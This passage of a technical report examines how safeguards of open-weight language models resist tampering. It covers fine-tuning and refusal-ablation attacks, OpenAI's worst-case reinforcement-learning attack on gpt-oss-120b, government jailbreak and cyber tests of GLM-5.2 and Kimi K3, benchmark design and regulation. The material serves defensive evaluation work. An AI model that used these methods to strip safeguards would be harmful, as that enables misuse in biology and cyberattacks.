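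Because accuracy stays about the same after the attack, the gap is roughly *A* × (*c* after − *c* before). If the attack raised compliance from 5% to 95% at every size, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90, or 0.50, at 1 billion parameters and 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.77, at 405 billion, even though both models were equally resistant. A widening gap therefore means that the stakes rise with size, not that resistance falls. Showing that resistance falls would require measuring how much effort recovery takes at each size, but Dombrowski and colleagues used the same 51 examples throughout.

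If anything, the product understates how much the stakes rise, because random guessing on four-option questions gives a score of 25%. After correction for guessing, the smallest Llama model scores about 40% and the largest about 80%.

The gap is also a poor way to compare two models for release, because it shrinks when a model readily complies with harmful requests before any attack. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct initially answered far more of these requests than the other Llama models did, which narrows its gap without making it safer. For open weights, the value of *D* after the attack is more useful.

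In the toolkit's tests, fine-tuning usually lowered the graded quality of a Llama model's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A utility limit based on written answers would therefore disqualify more attacks on small models than on large ones, making the small models look more resistant. A limit based on multiple-choice accuracy might miss the damage, since WMDP scores barely moved. Refusal ablation left answer quality almost unchanged.

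The largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, was too big for the standard procedure. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, the toolkit can fine-tune or ablate models of up to about 300 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. The largest Llama's weights take up 810 gigabytes at that precision, and eight 80-gigabyte GPUs hold 640. The team wrote separate code to fine-tune an 8-bit version and could not run refusal ablation on it, so the largest model was tested with one fewer attack and a different procedure for the remaining attacks. The team expects that built-in support for compressed models could let the toolkit handle more than a trillion parameters. A model with 3 trillion parameters would still need three such machines just to hold its weights at 4 bits.

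### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the most expensive attack anyone has described on a large open-weight model, and it was far larger than the attacks in TamperBench. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. The model is a mixture of experts with about 117 billion parameters, of which it uses about 5 billion for each token. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

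One attack targeted refusal alone, using reinforcement learning to reward compliance. With only mild tuning, it brought the refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero without lowering scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The other attacks added training meant to improve the model's skill in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises.

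OpenAI assessed the attacked model against its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the attacked model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The expert baselines below are 80th-percentile scores, except for the long-form questions, where the baseline is approximate.

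| Biology test | Expert baseline | Reached after the attack? | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% | Yes | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 20% | Yes | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | No | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | No | Lower | Significantly higher |

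The one-point lead over o3 is best treated as noise. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which tested the release version rather than the near-final version used in the study, puts o3 first on that test as well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the attacked model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

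The attack barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original model had never refused these tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as mismanaging time or misusing tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but on a live system they would attract notice.

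They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and the others would presumably have scored higher after the same fine-tuning. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to existing open models, which makes the conclusion about added risk more cautious. For the same reason, the study does not rank the four open models by tamper resistance.

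In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Much cheaper attacks can remove refusals from small models, so an attacker may need far less than the seven-figure budget to get most of the benefit. Wallace and colleagues did not look for the smallest budget that would work, so there is no recovery cost for gpt-oss to compare with those of smaller models.

The attack may also have been weaker than a real one could be. The researchers say they may have underestimated the model because they used small training sets and simple tools and did no further pretraining. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to previous ones, because a series of small increases can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like the cause.

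### The filter that made no visible difference

gpt-oss did have one safeguard based on missing knowledge. OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data for hazardous biological content, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model that scores about the same on general tests but had not had the same cut. They gave both models the same training against refusal. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, and it did not.

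This result does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering worked well, because the two interventions are hardly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on a narrow subject, and compared models that differed only in the filter. In the gpt-oss comparison, half of the dataset remained, and gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats the two results as a sign that the effect of filtering depends on how developers carry it out, and adds that precise comparisons are hard because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

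OpenAI also did not run the most direct test of a filter, which is to train the model on the documents the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues name this as a possible source of further gains. They suggest that extra biology text would not give an attacker a quick gain, because reducing such text seemed to have weakened the model so little, but they infer this without having tried the attack.

### METR's review and OpenAI's response

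Before running the experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI sent outside reviewers an early draft of the method with preliminary results from o4-mini. One reviewer, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025), made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI changed the tests in response to some of these recommendations. It corrected an earlier version of the protocol-error test, which had overestimated performance, and reran every model. It also added training data closer to that test and reported how much refusals, rather than lack of ability, explained low scores.

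OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight, and the difference appears to be a request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but did not share them or the reasons for them.

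This objection is substantial because the study's verdict depends on where the threshold for High is. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all but one of four biology evaluations, the protocol-error test. The attacked gpt-oss also fell short on that test. Without a published threshold, outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 but not how close either model was to High.

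OpenAI gave reasons for some of the recommendations it declined. It did not apply a best-of-several-attempts method to every evaluation, because partial experiments suggested little further gain. Another recommendation was to drop the protocol-error test from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because no other test gave the same signal.

The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model at length and then publishes it. That case matters for any attack budget because once one group has paid for the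 retraining, everyone else can download the improved model.

### Developers and governments in 2026

Other developers have published much less. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta described risk assessments of its Llama models without giving methods or results, that Alibaba had apparently tested Qwen2.5 only with its safeguards intact, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

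Government institutes have tested several of the large models released since then. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this testing. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's. Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, had reported no safeguard results for it.

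CAISI attacked GLM-5.2 only through prompts, using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did and less often than other Chinese models. CAISI states that it did not test any model with its built-in safeguards removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI switched off the closed American models' external filters when measuring capability, but every model kept its trained refusals.

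*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. It also covers DeepSeek V4-Pro, which CAISI had placed about eight months behind in overall capability in April. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the attempt a few times got past the refusal. AISI made no special effort to bring out either model's full ability, so its figures probably slightly understate what the models can do.

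In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot AI published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

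| Model | Published | Weights modified? | Attack budget | Tamper-resistance defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 up to 405 billion, Qwen2.5 up to 72 billion | 2025 | Yes | 51 harmful examples in the main attack | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Yes | Seven-figure computing budget assumed | Partial pretraining filtering |
| GLM-5.2, US test | July 2026 | No | Best of 30 public jailbreaks | None described |
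| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, UK test | 2026 | No modification described | A few repeated attempts after refusals | None described |
| Kimi K3, joint test | July 2026 | No modification described | No attack on safeguards described | None described |

The testers did not change the models' weights. Removing refusals would probably have made little difference in the cyber tests, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 carried out the exploit tasks without refusing, as gpt-oss had done with its hacking exercises a year earlier. However, the models do refuse some biology requests. When OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss, its score on long-form questions about biological threats rose from zero to above the expert baseline. A similar attack on GLM-5.2 could reveal much more than prompts did.

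### Defense comparisons above 70 billion parameters

We found no public study that compares several tamper-resistance defenses on a model above about 70 billion parameters, but one may exist because our search was limited. One arXiv query for work on removing safeguards from very large models returned no such comparison. We did not search specifically for defenses at that size or check the model cards that developers published in 2026.

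None of the known studies compares tamper-resistance defenses on very large models. TamperBench's run at 70 billion parameters used an undefended model. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* includes the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but it compares models with their developers' ordinary safety training. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral-8x22B, which has about 141 billion parameters, but compared four existing defenses only on models of up to 15.7 billion. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covers one model with one partial filter. Even for small models, Casper and colleagues wrote, benchmarks had not yet thoroughly compared all the main types of defense.

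The evidence from large models therefore supports one of the four claims extrapolated from small ones, that ordinary refusal training does not withstand tampering. Cheap fine-tuning defeated it on Llama models with far more than 8 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning defeated it on gpt-oss-120b. No known study has measured whether TAR would still outlast SEAM on a model of that size, or by how much.

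## How a standard evaluation could cover larger models

Nobody can afford to attack every defense on every model, so a standard evaluation has to choose which tests to pay for.

### The price of another model size

Compute can be measured in units of one fine-tuning trial on a dense 8-billion-parameter model. Hossain and colleagues put seven defenses into three such models, which gave them 21 defended models to attack. Forty trials for each of nine attacks would have required 360 runs per model, or 7,560 in total, and used about 13,000 units. Running the compute-heavy attack on the model's input only once per model reduced the total to about 6,900 units, or 328 per model.

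A dense 70-billion-parameter model needs 8.75 times as much arithmetic per token as the 8-billion-parameter model, so the same experiment at that size would take about 60,000 units of compute. The longest trials run for 1,024 steps of 16 examples, each with at most 2,048 tokens, for a total of at most 34 million tokens. On the 8-billion-parameter model, that takes up to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over an hour on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If every unit took that long, 60,000 units would cost about $200,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Most trials are shorter, which would lower this figure, but it excludes the cost of grading and of splitting each model across many GPUs. A large developer could easily pay for the experiment, but few university groups could.

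Applying the defenses takes additional compute, especially for those that simulate attacks during training, such as TAR. Filtering and DETER take far more compute to test because they require a new pretraining run at each model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 trillion pretraining tokens, over 40,000 times as many as the longest attack trial. People who run public benchmarks will have to extrapolate from smaller models for these defenses unless a developer pretrains large models with and without them.

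### Active and total parameters

A trial on Mistral Large 4 takes about 6.1 units of compute, less than one on a dense 70-billion-parameter model, because only its 49 billion active parameters add to the arithmetic. But memory depends on all of its trillion parameters. Full fine-tuning takes 16 terabytes, or 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, compared with two for the 8-billion-parameter model. LoRA on weights compressed to 4 bits might just fit on a machine with eight GPUs, but a test limited to that method would be weak evidence of how the model resists attackers with a cluster. An estimate of a trial's requirements should therefore include both compute and memory.

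Routing also means that each expert sees only part of the attacker's data. If Ergo used its 256 routed experts evenly, with 8 working on each token, each expert would process one in 32 tokens, or about as much text as 42 of TamperBench's 1,350 examples contain. Real routing is uneven, so some experts would get far more and others almost nothing. An attack budget that is ample for a dense model may therefore be too small for a mixture-of-experts model, and testers can check this cheaply on a small one before they rent a cluster.

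### Three designs

Suppose a benchmark covers seven defenses and an undefended control in each of two model families, which makes 16 models at each size. The table compares three ways to extend it. All three use TamperBench's protocol, and the comparison leaves out the resources needed to apply the defenses.

| Design | Models attacked | Cost in units | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
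| Full grid: every defense at 0.5, 2, 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters (dense), and on a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 96 | 106,000 | Reversals at any tested size | Changes beyond the largest model |
| Ladder: every defense at 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion | 64 | 28,000 | Steady trends and likely crossings | Sudden changes above 32 billion, and effects of a new architecture |
| Screen: every defense at 2 and 8 billion, then three defenses and a control at 70 billion in one family, then the release with and without its defense | 38 | 22,000 | Defenses that pass when small and fail when large, and weaknesses of the release itself | Good defenses that the screen discarded |

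The full grid gives the most direct evidence, but most of its budget goes to attacking large models protected by defenses that already failed on small ones.

The ladder costs about a quarter as much, and its 32-billion-parameter models account for three quarters of that. Repeating every search three times at the two smallest sizes would add only 12%. Its weakness is extrapolation. To predict how two defenses compare on a larger model, a tester can fit a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio between their recovery costs. The 95% prediction interval at log size *x*\* extends on either side of the line by

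*t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*\* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

where *n* is the number of sizes, *x̄* is their average log size, *s* is the typical scatter around the line, and *t* is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer sizes. With four sizes, *t* is 4.3. If *s* is 0.3, meaning that measured ratios are typically off by about 35%, the true ratio at 70 billion parameters could be 6.5 times higher or lower than predicted. At a trillion it could be 15 times higher or lower. So a ladder in one family could confirm a lead like DETER's over filtering, but not the order of two defenses whose recovery costs differ by a factor of two.

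If both families share the same slope, combining them narrows the uncertainty to a factor of 2.7 at 70 billion parameters and 3.7 at a trillion. The tester would have to check that assumption, and Gemma 2's apparently reversed trend is a reason to doubt it. The formula also assumes that the line stays straight, but DETER's line did not.

The screen needs the fewest resources and is the only design besides the full grid that tests a model of the size people will download. For post-training defenses, it is the best use of limited resources as long as it doesn't discard good candidates. Glarou and Jaggi used a similar approach to choose a suppression method for DETER. They compared gradient ascent with six alternatives at 113 million parameters and took only the best performers to 224 million, where gradient ascent still appeared to lead. Nobody knows how the discarded alternatives would have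 done at the larger size.

For pretraining defenses, the ladder is the realistic choice, but with much smaller models.

### What to hold fixed and what to retune

A comparison across model sizes should use the same test on every model but let the attacker and the defender adapt to each one.

| Part of the evaluation | At each new size |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, grader and recovery level | Keep fixed |
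| Pool of fine-tuning data | Keep fixed, and vary the amount as part of the attack budget |
| Number of settings tried per attack | Keep fixed, even though each try costs more |
| Attack learning rate, number of steps, prompt format and LoRA rank | Search again, with and without the defense |
| Defense strength, learning rate and choice of layers | Search again, with the same number of tries for every defense |

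Searching over optimizers is probably unnecessary. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues let the attacker choose among three optimizers, and the strongest attacks used the standard one. The choice of attacks is harder to narrow. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the first 21 models they tested. Running only that attack and the two types of ordinary harmful fine-tuning would cut the work per model from 328 units to 120. But a defense can have a weakness that undefended models don't share, so the large test should also include whichever attack did best against that defense on the small model.

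Tuning a defense against one attack can produce a defense that stops only that attack. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and the simplified TAR against an attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, then searched for the best full-strength LoRA attack on each finished model. Under those full-strength attacks, every model scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness, including the Booster version of Qwen3-8B that had scored 0.07 under the limited attack. Tuning reduced the side effects in five of six cases. The tuning searches were small, with 30 tries to set 12 parameters for Booster and 9 for TAR, so a larger search might have found better versions.

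Testers should also compare defenses at similar levels of side effects. Glarou and Jaggi varied the strength of suppression and plotted the difficulty of the attack against the damage to general ability. Stronger suppression helped at first, but further increases added damage with little extra resistance. Plotting this curve for each defense would show whether one is better at every level of damage or only seems stronger because its developer set it to a higher strength. Testing three strengths per defense would triple the number of attack runs, which is practical in the screen but less so at 70 billion parameters.

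The utility limit also needs care, because a fixed percentage affects weak and strong models differently. TamperBench measures MMLU-Pro accuracy on 560 questions. Under the 10% limit, an attack on a model with 45% accuracy may lower that accuracy by 4.5 points. The standard error of one measurement is 2.1 points, so chance will often decide whether a borderline attack counts. An attack on a model with 80% accuracy may lower it by 8 points, and the standard error is only 1.7 points. Rerunning the best few attacks with more questions would reduce the measurement error and take little extra compute. To address the difference in allowed loss, the benchmark could report results under two or three limits.

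### Units for the attack budget

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the competing measures of an attack (tokens, steps, compute and effort) among the problems that existing toolkits have not fully solved. No single unit will do, so a useful report would give:

- the number of unique harmful or subject-specific examples, and their tokens
- the total tokens processed, counting repeated passes and any harmless text
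- the arithmetic operations and peak memory of the successful run
- the number of settings tried, including failures, and the compute for the whole search

A report should list the compute used for the whole search separately from the compute used for the successful run. The successful run may be only one of 40, but someone who copies published settings can skip the search.

If a model still resists at the end of a 1,000-step attack, the evaluation should record that recovery takes more than 1,000 steps. Recording 1,000 as the measured value would make the strongest defenses look weaker than they are and flatten any trend with model size. The same attack must also succeed on the undefended version of the model first.

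### Recording a prediction before the large test

The team should publish a dated prediction before it attacks the large model, because people who have seen the large-model results can easily find a trend in the small-model results that would have predicted them. The prediction should give a recovery cost with a 90% interval for each shortlisted defense, the probability that one defense in each pair will outrank the other, and whether each defense is expected to meet a stated limit. It should also set the attack budget and the rules for excluding failed runs.

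The Brier score is a simple way to grade the probabilities. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given to an order and *o* is 1 if that order is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If a team gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three expected orders and only the last is wrong, its score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.14.

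A harder benchmark is a rule that always gives the small-model order an 80% chance of holding, the rate at which small models ordered pairs correctly in DataDecide. If tampering results transfer equally often, this rule scores 0.16, and a model of scaling trends is useful only if it scores better. About nine in ten recovery costs should fall inside their 90% intervals. A release with three defenses gives only three pairs, which is too few to show whether a forecasting method works, so teams would need to use the same format across many releases and pool the results.

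### Failure on a small model

The case for screening defenses on small models is that a failure is more conclusive than a pass. One successful attack proves that a defended model can be broken, but a model that survives every tested attack might still fall to an untested one. However, concluding from a broken small model that the same defense would fail on a large one requires assuming that the defense does not improve much with model size.

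A hypothetical example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose 10 out of 100 defenses would hold on a large model. In two cases, the small-model test rejects 81 of the other 90 defenses but passes different numbers of the 10 that would hold.

| | Good defenses that pass the small test | Chance that a defense that failed is good | Chance that a defense that passed is good |
|---|---|---|---|
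| Resistance changes little with size | 7 of 10 | 3 of 84 (4%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Many defenses improve with size | 2 of 10 | 8 of 89 (9%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

In the first case, the familiar argument works well. A defense that fails is almost certainly bad, and one that passes is still slightly more likely to be bad than good. In the second case, failure lowers the chance that a defense is good only from 10% to 9%, and the screen discards eight of the ten good defenses. People trust a failed test partly because most defenses are bad to begin with.

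On the available evidence, current post-training defenses are closer to the first case. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, the best attack on TAR succeeded more often on the 8-billion-parameter Llama than on the 1-billion-parameter one. Pretraining defenses may be closer to the second. DETER's lead over filtering grew from 3-fold to 20-fold, so a screen at 113 million parameters that required a 5-fold lead would have rejected it. Details of the method can also matter more at larger sizes. Glarou and Jaggi compared versions of DETER that kept separate or shared optimizer records, both trained with AdamW. The separate version took 8% more fine-tuning to undo than the shared one at 113 million parameters and 36% more at 224 million. Although each figure comes from a single fine-tuning seed, a screen at the smaller size that treated differences under 10% as ties would have missed this advantage.

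Testing at two small sizes reduces the risk of wrongly rejecting a defense, since one that does badly at 2 billion parameters but much better at 8 billion belongs on the shortlist. The screen also needs some weak attacks, because if a strong attack breaks every defense, all of them score near the maximum and none can show improvement. To estimate how many rejections are mistaken, the benchmark should include one randomly chosen rejected defense in each large test. If ten such retests found no good defense, the true share of mistaken rejections could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), so measuring it well would take years of releases.

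### When the order hardly matters

A skeptic could object that ranking defenses at 70 billion parameters is a waste of money when strong attacks defeat all the refusal defenses at 8 billion. Knowing which of seven broken defenses is the least broken would not help someone decide whether to publish weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* partly supports this view. It argues that an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make tampering more burdensome. Even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear whether finding the training data is much of an obstacle.

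The skeptic is mostly right about today's refusal defenses. A developer with $200,000 to spend would learn more from thoroughly attacking its own release than from ranking Booster, SDD and T-Vaccine on a larger Llama. But the objection doesn't apply to safeguards that keep knowledge out of the model, which TamperBench's experiments leave out. Models trained on filtered data have resisted attacks that quickly defeated post-training defenses. Attacking them also takes different data, which could matter to an attacker without specialist knowledge. Rankings also help researchers decide which methods to improve, although small models may be good enough for that. A sensible benchmark would therefore omit the 70-billion-parameter stage whenever no defense survives the screen, and the money should go to attacking the release instead.

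### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring such tests. It is voluntary, and providers of the most advanced models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and that take account of how the company releases the model. They must also test whether the safeguards withstand this pressure. The depth of testing depends on how heavily the company relies on the safeguard when it judges the risk acceptable, so a developer that relied on tamper resistance to justify publishing weights would have to test it thoroughly.

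The code requires testers to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, which rules out a minimal attempt with one learning rate, but it does not prescribe an attack budget or a list of attacks. It also calls for enough compute to repeat runs, and gives 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations. That schedule is feasible even for a trillion-parameter model. If the model has 49 billion active parameters, TamperBench's full set of attacks would take about five days of training on 200 GPUs at a tenth of the speed assumed above.

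A good result on a small model would not exempt a larger model in the same family. The code lets a company skip outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and must have no known difference in architecture or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. A larger model will usually score higher, so it would fail the first condition. The exemption could cover a smaller version of a large model that the company has already assessed.

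Extrapolation can still inform the safety margin that signatories must add when they judge a risk. Samwald and colleagues say this margin should reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For tampering tests, a public record of scored predictions would show how accurate such predictions have been.

These commitments apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the obligations on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

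California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and reporting critical safety incidents. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. None of these duties specifies a fine-tuning attack to test against, but if a company described such tests in its framework, outsiders could hold it to them.

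SB 53 may not cover even the largest open models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross the EU's threshold after 16 trillion training tokens and California's after 160 trillion. The latter is over ten times the number of tokens Meta used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, and Kimi's actual total may be above or below either threshold.

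New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Neither duty in itself requires a tampering test. When RAISE was still a bill, it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under wording like that, a developer could argue that harm from a tampered model resulted from someone else's actions.

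### Reporting and staged release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sets out research problems rather than a test protocol, but following its advice would change current benchmarks. It calls for tests of the full range of modifications. Researchers have shown that pruning a model, merging it with another, compressing it or distilling it can weaken safeguards, but they have not yet used these methods to attack tamper-resistant models. The paper also recommends working out which attack settings a test needs, because trying them all takes too many resources. Finally, it calls for infrastructure that can evaluate thousands of models, because people keep publishing modified versions.

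It also urges developers to be open about their methods and results, as well as their weights. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025. Six reported something about selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

Finally, the review recommends research on releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for problems before they give up control. One possible stage is a service that lets outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing for an open release this way would usually not want to restrict the training data, because the aim is to see realistic misuse. Independent testers could also use the service to attack a trillion-parameter model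 without owning 200 GPUs, which could solve their memory problem. But they could only use the kinds of fine-tuning the service offered, so someone with the full weights would still have to test the other attacks.
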